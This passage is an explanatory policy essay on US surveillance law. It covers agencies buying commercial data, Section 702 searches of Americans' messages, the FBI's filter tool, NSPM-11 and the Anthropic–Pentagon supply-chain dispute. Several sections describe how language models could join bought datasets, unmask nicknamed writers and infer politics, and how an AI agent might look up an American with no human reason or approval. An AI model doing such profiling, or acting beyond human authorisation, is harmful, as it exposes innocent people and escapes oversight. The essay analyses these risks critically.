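*Chatrie* did not decide the question. The majority never discussed purchases, and both sides can quote its opinion, because one passage says the police intrude when they "demand" location data and another says they intrude when they "acquire" it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would treat the data as the user's property. That approach might help someone whose data a company sold in breach of its promises, but perhaps not someone who had accepted terms that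 allowed the sale.

The critics have the stronger case on location data, since a warrant requirement protects very little if the government can buy the same data without one. But winning on location data would not stop the government from buying other personal data. Alito pointed out that shopping, payment and search histories still seem to fall under the third-party doctrine, although they can reveal as much about someone's private life. And a person who wanted to sue would first have to find out about the purchase.

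### What a language model adds

Suppose an agency has bought location trails from phones, with no names attached, and a set of household profiles. *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Ruiz, 2026) describes such profiles as combining utility bills, car registrations, credit information and past addresses. The agency has also copied the posts on an internet forum whose members use nicknames. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, could help turn all this into a searchable file on named people.

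1. It joins the datasets. Older software, such as a Palantir tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), linked records that shared a name or a phone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A language model can read posts, reports and transcripts as they are and pick out the facts that seem to concern the same person.
2. It names the people. This is often possible without AI, because the places where a phone spends its nights and its working hours tend to give away its owner. Nicknamed posts are harder, but a model can recognise a writer from the subject matter and style. In studies that Just Security cites, models matched such accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of interviews after researchers had removed the identifying details.
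3. It infers what nobody wrote down. Models can estimate people's politics from text that does not state them. A phone that spends one evening a week at a union hall adds a likely association.
4. It answers questions in ordinary language. An analyst can ask who in the file is likely to join a protest against immigration raids. Older investigations mostly started with a suspect and looked for evidence, but this one starts with a belief and produces a list of suspects.

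A large enough team could have done most of this by hand, so the main change is the cost. Cheaper analysis would help an agency looking for a foreign spy's network as much as one looking for the president's critics.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He was not neutral, since he was defending his company's refusal to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance. But according to a *New York Times* report cited in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, the department had specifically wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

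The studies do not show how well an agency's system would work on a whole population. Identifying some people in a small set of interviews is much easier than identifying everyone in a country. Models can also be overconfident. In a study cited by Just Security, five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by between 20 and 60 percent. Newer models may estimate their own accuracy better, but when an agency is searching for a very rare type of person, even an extremely accurate tool produces mostly false alarms.

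### Screening a whole population

In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, 3,000 are plotting attacks. A screening tool correctly classifies 99 percent of the plotters and 99 percent of everyone else, which is a generous assumed accuracy.

The tool flags 2,970 plotters and misses 30. It also flags 1 percent of the 299,997,000 innocent people, or about 3 million, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Spending an hour on each flag would take about 1,500 officers a full year.

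A second check can improve this a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the tool's. Suppose the second check is also right 99 percent of the time, and the agency applies it to everyone the tool has flagged.

| | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool alone | 2,970 | about 3 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| With an independent second check | about 2,940 | about 30,000 | about 1 in 11 |
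| With a second check that repeats all the tool's mistakes | 2,970 | about 3 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Even with the independent check, most flags are wrong and the agency misses about 60 plotters. Real independence is also hard to achieve. Another model that reads the same bought data will probably misjudge many of the same people, and an analyst who has seen the tool's answer and is inclined to trust it may do the same. Just Security adds that analysts may fear blame more for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one. Evidence from a different source, such as an interview or a witness, is more likely to expose the tool's mistakes, but collecting it for 3 million people would be very expensive.

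A supporter of screening could answer that the tool still narrows the search. A person chosen at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a plotter, and a flagged person's chance is about a hundred times higher. That might justify a quick look at information the agency already holds, but it is far below the fair probability that a judge would need to issue a warrant. However, an agency doesn't need a warrant to put someone on a watchlist, question them at the border or refuse them an immigration benefit, and the person may never learn that a false alarm was the reason.

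The same tool works far better on a short list. If investigators already have evidence linking 1,000 people to a plot, and 100 of them are really involved, the tool will flag 99 plotters and only 9 innocent people. Requiring some evidence against a person before the agency examines their data therefore makes the flags more reliable and protects everyone else's privacy. However, the agency will not find plotters who have left no other trace.

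### The agencies' own rules

In 2024 the American intelligence community adopted a Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information, which calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data. For example, an agency might limit who can see a dataset, require written reasons and approval before anyone uses it, or delete information about US persons.

A dataset is sensitive if it contains either a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information or more than a minimal volume of data about Americans' activities that shows a "pattern of life" over an extended period.

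Just Security mainly criticizes the framework for letting each agency decide what these terms mean and which protections to apply. An agency could fairly defend discretion over unusual datasets by saying that it buys everything from shipping records to lists of phones, and that no single rule fits them all. But that does not explain why the framework fails to name phone location data as sensitive, when the Supreme Court has twice ruled that the government conducts a search by obtaining it from a phone or technology company.

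The framework also doesn't address how language models can weaken its protections. For example, removing names from a dataset protects people less if a model can work out whose data it is. The framework covers only the intelligence community. That excludes ICE, which has had contracts for tools that use phone location data from brokers.

### Whether Congress should stop the purchases

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have prohibited federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never took it up, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

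Members of both parties have since proposed similar measures. One, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, had not passed by August 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Security Without a Blank Check*. Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert have introduced a broader bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act. According to Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches*, it would require a warrant for personal data held by banks, internet companies and brokers, which would undo much of the third-party doctrine. It would also let people sue federal employees who violated that requirement.

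About 130 civil society organisations had asked Congress to add a ban on such purchases to its renewal of Section 702. Congress instead let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, which removed the deadline that might have forced a vote.

The agencies' defenders argue that a ban would deprive them of useful intelligence. The Spokesman-Review reports that government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it ignored openly available data about adversaries. This argument is strongest for data about foreigners, which a law could exempt. But a broker's file may mix Americans with foreigners, and a phone trail with no name attached doesn't show its owner's nationality, so an agency might have to examine records before it knew whether the law allowed it to.

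When the Biden administration opposed the bill in 2024, it also argued that foreign adversaries and private companies could go on buying the same data, so Americans would gain no privacy while their own agencies lost a source. A hostile intelligence service could indeed use such data to follow American soldiers home. But Congress can restrict foreign buyers as well as American agencies. In the same month as the House vote, it barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A buyer in another country might still resell the data to them, so the ban probably has gaps.

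The comparison with private companies is less convincing. A company that knows where someone sleeps can exploit that knowledge, but it cannot arrest or deport them. The objection does show that a ban on government purchases would leave the data on the market, where thieves and foreign spies could still get it. A general privacy law limiting what companies may collect and sell would restrict every buyer, but as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes, the United States lacks such federal protections.

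## Searching intercepted messages when software does the sorting

Besides buying data, an agency can obtain Americans' private information without a warrant by searching messages it intercepted while watching someone abroad. Section 702 allows the interception, and Congress has added rules about searching those messages for information on an American. The rules mainly concern searches that begin with a name or an email address, but software can now pick out a person's messages without either.

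### From a foreign target to an American's emails

Suppose the NSA suspects a broker in Dubai of buying missile parts for a hostile government. He often writes to Laura, an American who runs a machine shop in Ohio and knows nothing about missiles. Her emails can reach an FBI agent's screen in the stages below. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes most of them.

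1. Certification. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the FISC to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures for getting it. The present categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. The court can approve the programme for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets.
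2. Targeting. An NSA analyst picks a "selector", such as the broker's email address. The analyst needs evidence that its user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have relevant information. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).
3. Collection. The government orders American companies to help. Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, explains that it can take messages from the main cables of the internet or get them from an email provider. The broker's correspondence includes Laura's half of it.
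4. Minimisation. Agencies must limit what they keep and share. A report about the broker should normally leave out Laura's name unless readers need it to understand the intelligence.
5. Query. Analysts search the stored messages, using terms such as a name or a phone number.
6. Audit. Officials check afterwards whether the queries followed the rules.

The agencies call the capture of Laura's emails "incidental collection". They may legally keep what she wrote to the broker, but they may not target him as a pretext for reading her mail. They also may not collect messages that merely mention him, a practice they stopped in 2017 and Congress banned in 2024. Nobody outside the government knows how many Americans are in Laura's position. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists this lack of data among the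 complaints that reached Congress.

The FBI receives unprocessed messages from about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to a full national security investigation. That is more than 10,000 targets, each of whom may write to many people.

### What an agent must do before looking up an American

Every agency's queries must have an intelligence purpose and a specific factual basis, and must be designed to avoid retrieving unnecessary information. Congress set stricter rules for the FBI because the bureau also investigates ordinary crimes. Its agents had run baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026).

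Since the 2024 reforms, an agent who wants to search for Laura must first write down the facts that justify the search and get approval from a supervisor or an attorney. The FBI must record those reasons, the search term, the date and the agent's name, and the Justice Department audits the search later. An agent can skip the approval if the search might help prevent death or serious injury. Searches for politicians or journalists need the deputy director's approval, and searches for religious organisations need an attorney's. With a few exceptions, the FBI may not search the messages solely for evidence of a crime.

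The FBI reported 119,383 queries about Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, and the bureau gave no reason for the increase in its letter to Congress, The Record reported. The oversight board's staff think the reforms have deterred unnecessary searches, but they also heard that agents avoid some useful ones because of the paperwork and fear that a mistake will damage their careers. The board had only one of its five members when it released these findings, too few to conduct official oversight business, as Nextgov reported in *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

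### The filter and the sealed ruling

In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that a filter in the FBI's software let agents bypass these rules and find Americans' messages. An agent could choose a case number or an account from a drop-down menu and review the messages of people in contact with it, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

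In the hypothetical case, an agent searches for the broker's address, which needs no special approval because the broker is a foreigner. The search returns 4,000 messages. The agent then selects Laura from a list of the people the broker wrote to and sees only her emails, without the written reasons and approval that typing her name into the search would have required.

The Justice Department told the FISC about the uncounted searches in February 2025, and the FBI switched the filter off the next month. Accounts differ on what happened next. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), a Romanian article based on WIRED's reporting, says the FBI restored the filter after changes the Justice Department had approved. The Brennan Center describes a second, similar tool. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which supports the programme, says the FBI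 now records and restricts each use of the filter as if it were several separate queries.

The FISC considered such filters again in a ruling of 17 March 2026, which remains secret. The best public account comes from news reports collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The *New York Times* reported that the court treated narrowing the results to one American's messages as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. WIRED reported that analysts had used filters without the required approvals, written reasons and records. The court still let the programme continue for another year. The ruling also applies to the NSA and the CIA, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), which cites the *Times*.

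The public does not know the court's reasoning, how many Americans' messages analysts singled out, or whether anyone did so for an improper purpose. The Justice Department reportedly appealed, but no outcome is public.

The law required the government to release the opinion or a summary of its legal conclusions by 13 September. It missed that deadline, although Attorney General Todd Blanche had told senators in July that he expected to meet it. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote that the opinion documented "serious abuses" and demanded its release by 6 November. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described it as unpublished. The government had released the previous year's ruling, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), within six months.

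The oversight board's staff judged that the FBI's original filter probably posed little risk to privacy, because it rarely showed agents anything their first search had not already found. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center also told The American Prospect (2026) that agents used the filter on messages they had already pulled from the larger collection, but she thinks the practice evaded the rules.

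Her conclusion seems right. The filter made it easy to read all of Laura's messages, which an agent with 4,000 messages might otherwise never have read. Congress wanted agents to justify their interest in a particular American, and an agent who picks her name from a menu shows the same interest as one who types it.

### What a 99 percent compliance rate leaves out

Eight days after the secret ruling, officials said in a fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, that 98.9 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans had followed the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that FBI director Kash Patel has since told Congress that the figure is over 99 percent.

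A compliance rate covers only the searches that auditors know about. Suppose the FBI logs 1,000 queries about Americans and auditors find that 989 followed the rules, a rate of 98.9 percent. Suppose agents also use a filter to single out Americans without approval or a record. Unless there was an emergency, all of the filter searches broke the rules, but the rate doesn't include them because the auditors never see them.

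| Unlogged searches | Compliance rate that auditors report | Share of all searches that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 500 | 98.9% | 65.9% |
| 4,000 | 98.9% | 19.8% |

Auditors who made no mistakes would still report 98.9 percent in every row, and checking each logged query twice, as the FBI now does, wouldn't change that. The numbers are invented, and no published estimate shows which row is closest to the truth. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the FBI's real number of searches might be much higher than the official one, and the Brennan Center thinks the total for 2024 probably can't be recovered.

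The rate is still useful to Congress because it suggests that agents who go through the formal process usually have an acceptable reason. A few years ago, they often did not have one. The Justice Department's inspector general found a similar rate, 98.6 percent, for the year to April 2025. But he found that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff, and he could not conclude that its problems were "entirely in the past".

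### When a model reads the messages

The filter showed an agent a list of people to choose from, but a language model could make the choice itself. The law defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve the stored communications of Americans or information about them. It also requires a record of each "United States person query term", a phrase that FindLaw's *In re* quotes from an earlier dispute over FBI record-keeping. Such a term is easy to identify when an agent types a name, but much harder when someone gives a model a general instruction.

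| What happens to Laura's emails | Whether it is a query about an American |
|---|---|
| An analyst asks a model to summarise everything Laura wrote | Almost certainly, because the analyst has used her name as a search term |
| An analyst asks which of the broker's contacts may be helping him, and the model names Laura | Unclear, because the analyst did not name anyone except the broker |
| A model ranks all incoming messages by importance and puts Laura's at the top | Probably not on a literal reading, because nobody entered a term |
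| An AI agent investigating the broker decides to look up Laura | Probably, but no person has written a reason or approved it |

An agency could argue that the second case is an ordinary search by subject. An analyst who searches the messages for "centrifuge" has not searched for an American, even if an American sent one of the messages it returns. The agency could also argue that no human reads most of what the model processes, so a model that discards irrelevant messages may protect privacy better than an analyst who has to open them all.

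That argument works for a model that only discards messages. It is weaker when the model produces a list of suspicious Americans, because an official then has what a search by name would have provided and can act on it. The rule about a specific factual basis also no longer makes sense. An agent can give reasons for suspecting Laura before typing her name, but no such reasons exist if the model's list is what first brings her under suspicion.

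If the press reports are accurate, the March ruling would cover part of this problem. An analyst clicking on Laura's name in the model's list to see only her emails looks just like an analyst using the filter. The ruling may not cover the earlier step, in which the model reads everyone's messages and decides whom to list, and no published decision appears to settle that question.

The 2024 law offers another possible answer, since it requires an FBI attorney to approve a query that uses "batch job technology (or successor tool)", meaning software that runs many searches at once. An AI agent that looks up a hundred people in a minute could well be a successor tool. But if the attorney approved the whole batch at once, no one would have to explain why it included Laura.

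In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Faiza Patel (2026) argues that language models weaken the rules protecting Americans in this kind of surveillance. Congress could restore some of that protection by defining a query by its result, so that software would have to make a record whenever it singled out an American's messages for an official. Software can easily keep such records, but no supervisor could seriously consider thousands of requests for approval a day. A workable rule might require logging everything the model selects, with approval needed only before a person opens it. Even then, the official might already have learned what the messages said from the model's summary.

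### The case for the programme and the case for a warrant

The government has a strong argument that Section 702 is useful. Information collected under it appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59 percent the year before. The oversight board's staff say it has helped capture terrorists, defend infrastructure from cyberattacks and intercept illegal drugs. The staff also learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that the government averted partly by searching the collected data for information about Americans.

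Some of those Americans are victims. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 American identities to other agencies that asked for them, nearly twice as many as in 2024. According to ODNI, a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure caused the increase. If an agency could not search for a power company's name, it might be slower to warn the company.

These figures have limits. An article in the president's briefing may use a Section 702 intercept for only one minor detail, and outsiders cannot examine the secret cases. Most of the evidence also concerns intercepting foreigners' messages, which a warrant rule for searches about Americans would not affect.

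Supporters say a warrant is legally unnecessary because the government already holds the messages lawfully. CSIS's *Section 702* compares an FBI query to getting a suspect's tax return from the tax authorities. It adds that the FISC has ruled four times that such a query is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. Officials also object on practical grounds. Christopher Wray, Patel's predecessor, said agents usually run these queries early in an investigation, before they have the evidence a judge would require.

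The comparison with tax returns is imperfect because a taxpayer knows that the government has the return, while Laura does not know that it has her emails, and no judge approved taking them. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching stored Section 702 messages must itself be reasonable. The case concerned Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident whose communications the FBI had searched several times in 2011. In February 2025 a district judge ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant, but allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. The government's use of such searches was again before the appeals court in May 2026, according to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Report Warns of FBI's Warrantless Searches of Americans' Communications* (2026).

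A warrant rule could exempt emergencies and victims who agree to a search, which would answer some of the government's objections. It would still prevent some early searches of the kind Wray described. The workload looks more manageable now, because 7,413 queries a year is about 20 a day, compared with more than 300 a day in 2022. But the rule would achieve little if agents could get the same messages through a filter or model whose use did not legally count as a query.

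### The lapse of June 2026

In 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, but about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to defeat it, and Congress passed a ten-day extension.

On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal. The bill would have required FBI attorneys to approve searches for Americans and created criminal penalties for deliberate misuse, but it had no warrant requirement. House leaders had attached a ban on a government digital currency, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. Congress then passed a 45-day extension, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On 5 June the Senate voted 52–47 against taking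 up the House bill.

By then many Democrats who had supported the programme opposed renewing it, because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198 on 11 June, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

The interception has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders, and the directives issued to companies under them, stay in force until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that the March approval therefore keeps the programme going until 17 March 2027. Companies that cooperate are still protected from lawsuits, and the FISC can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. The rules on queries also still apply.

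After that date, the government would generally need an ordinary FISA order, based on probable cause, for each target. It might get one for the Dubai broker, but it could hardly get them for 350,000 people. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Such an executive order could revive the earlier dispute over how far a president may conduct surveillance without Congress.

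According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might stop complying. Supporters also fear that officials would not have time to get new court orders if Congress waited until just before the March deadline. Goitein replies that once the government applies for new certifications, the existing ones continue until the court rules. That presumably requires Congress to renew the law first.

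Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027 in the November elections, so the timing of renewal also affects what the law will say. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports the programme and expects the new Congress to pass a very different version. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some supporters want to renew it sooner by adding it to the annual defence bill. On 12 November, 27 groups asked congressional leaders not to do this, because members who wanted a warrant requirement could then object only by voting against the whole defence budget.

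Wyden told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Mark Warner, who wants a renewal this year, thinks it can pass only as part of a larger bill. As of 18 November, the negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

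## Presidential rules and suppliers' contract terms

Congress has passed no general law on what the military and the intelligence agencies may do with AI. Statutes on warrants, troops and stored messages still apply, but none settles whether a model may label someone a terrorist or choose a target. Presidents have filled part of this gap with memoranda to their officials, and AI companies have filled another part with conditions in their contracts. In 2026, two of those conditions led to a long legal fight between the Defense Department and Anthropic.

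### The rules of 2024

Joe Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024. Its official title, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives in full, promised to advance American leadership in AI, use it for national security and foster its safety. The detailed limits were in a framework that the White House published with the memorandum. It prohibited agencies from using AI for certain purposes, including to:

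- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimate the civilian casualties of a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

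Other uses were allowed but classed as "high-impact", so agencies had to take extra precautions. These uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone so that soldiers or police could act against them, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect their liberty or job.

Before using AI this way, an agency had to assess the risks and expected benefits, check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions. Someone who had not built the system had to review it. The agency also had to train the system's operators, keep a human responsible for its decisions, monitor it in use and list it in an annual inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year if they would seriously obstruct critical work.

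The framework had weaknesses. The word "solely" left the same loophole as in the military's intelligence manual, because an agency could often cite another reason for tracking a protester. Two of the other prohibitions applied only to conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. The agencies also mostly checked their own compliance. But an inspector could get a yes-or-no answer to a specific question, such as whether software had made a final immigration decision.

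### The four pillars of NSPM-11

Donald Trump replaced these rules with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, and groups the new policy under four pillars.

- Adoption: agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers.
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, and may build their own where a commercial product would be insecure or unsuitable.
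- Assurance: the AI must work as required, cope with unexpected conditions, follow the objectives people set for it and allow them to monitor and correct it.
- Accountability: agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads answer for this.

The assurance pillar also contains the memorandum's main demand on suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this protection during a battle, because most commercial models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and a supplier could otherwise cut off access or change a model's behaviour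 overnight.

The same rule could delay the response to a malfunctioning model. A supplier that finds that its agents can bypass their limits would normally repair the model or switch it off at once. Under a strict version of the clause, it would first have to get approval from an official, who might not know what the repair does. A contract could avoid this by naming someone who can approve emergency repairs at any hour, but the memorandum does not require it.

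As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They may end a contract for default, which treats the company as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no proof of fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance to keep a tool that an operation needs. They must report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the rule doesn't require them to send Congress a copy. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects the pillars to become contract requirements.

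NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. Officials had until 3 September to issue a classified annex and a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the White House budget office's rules for civilian agencies, which already require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. A policy that copied those rules would restore many of the safeguards of 2024. But "to the extent appropriate" would also let officials leave them out. The annex may contain further limits or further permissions, and the public cannot tell which. (NSM-25 had a classified annex too.)

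MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a related Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September. Staff must review and test AI-written code at least about as strictly as human-written code, and a person must approve AI-made changes to functions that affect security or safety. Suppliers of AI coding services must guarantee in their contracts that they won't share the government's data or use it to train outside models, and must let officials audit how the services are used. These rules help guard against leaks and faulty software, but they do not limit what the military may do with a working system.

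NSPM-11 includes a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable in court. Presidential memoranda usually end with such a clause, as NSM-25 did. If an agency watches someone in breach of the accountability pillar, that person therefore cannot sue under the memorandum and would have to show that the agency broke a statute or the Constitution. Only the president and his officials can enforce the pillar, and a president can rewrite it at any time.

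Experts disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* points out that both presidents' rules make human commanders responsible for what AI does. But Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy.

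He is right about the principle, but the loss of detail matters because "consistent with civil liberties" is much harder to check than a list of forbidden uses. The memorandum's promise of privacy also refers only to "American citizens", while surveillance law protects US persons, who include lawful permanent residents. Those residents keep their rights under the statutes.

### Autonomous weapons

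The Pentagon already had a policy on one of the most disputed uses. Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot.

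Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military uses them. Some defensive systems are exempt if a person supervises them. The Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can detect and fire at an incoming missile on its own, because a sailor might not react in time. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

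Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision of the Defense Department's directive clarified the approval process without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to use waivers sparingly and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

NSPM-11 gave the Defense Secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. A week after it was signed, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgement. One of his questions was how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from hitting American troops (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Horowitz considers an update sensible because the technology has changed a great deal. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,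 also favours an update, and argues that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. No new version appears to have become public by December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide.

An unpublished April revision of the military's doctrine on choosing targets suggests where the policy may be heading. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine states that humans currently initiate actions. It foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

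A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. But a person who initiates an attack can prevent a mistake by doing nothing, while a person who only monitors has to notice the mistake and stop it in time, which gets harder as the system gets faster.

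### How the Anthropic dispute began

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic says the use began in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. UA.News' *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case* reports that the company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI also received Pentagon contracts that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

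Anthropic was an unusually willing supplier at first. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, and it offered a government version, Claude Gov, that refused fewer requests involving sensitive material.

The disagreement began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the department were negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then gave up all but two of its restrictions. The remaining two barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

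Anthropic's objection was partly technical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the company held that Claude was not ready for safe use in either surveillance or weapons without a human operator. A language model can produce errors that sound certain, and without a human operating the weapon, nobody may catch an error before someone dies. Dario Amodei also worried that Claude might be too effective at surveillance.

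The Pentagon argued that lawful military decisions belong to the government. It feared that a supplier able to build limits into a model might stop it from doing something the military needed, and the court later found this fear reasonable. The department could hold this view without planning mass surveillance or fully autonomous attacks, because a commander might disagree with Anthropic about whether a particular task counted as either.

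In February 2026 officials threatened both to exclude the company as a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. Amodei kept the two limits and replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

### The designation and the two lawsuits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the government's measures against Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Between then and 3 March they ordered all federal agencies to stop using them permanently, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

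Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly for a different problem, such as a foreign manufacturer hiding a back door in a router. But ending Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude in other defence contractors' software, whereas a designation under these laws can affect those contractors too. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and prohibited contractors from using them in work for the department.

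The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
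| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling found | The designation was unlawful (27 August 2026) | The designation was lawful (25 September 2026) |

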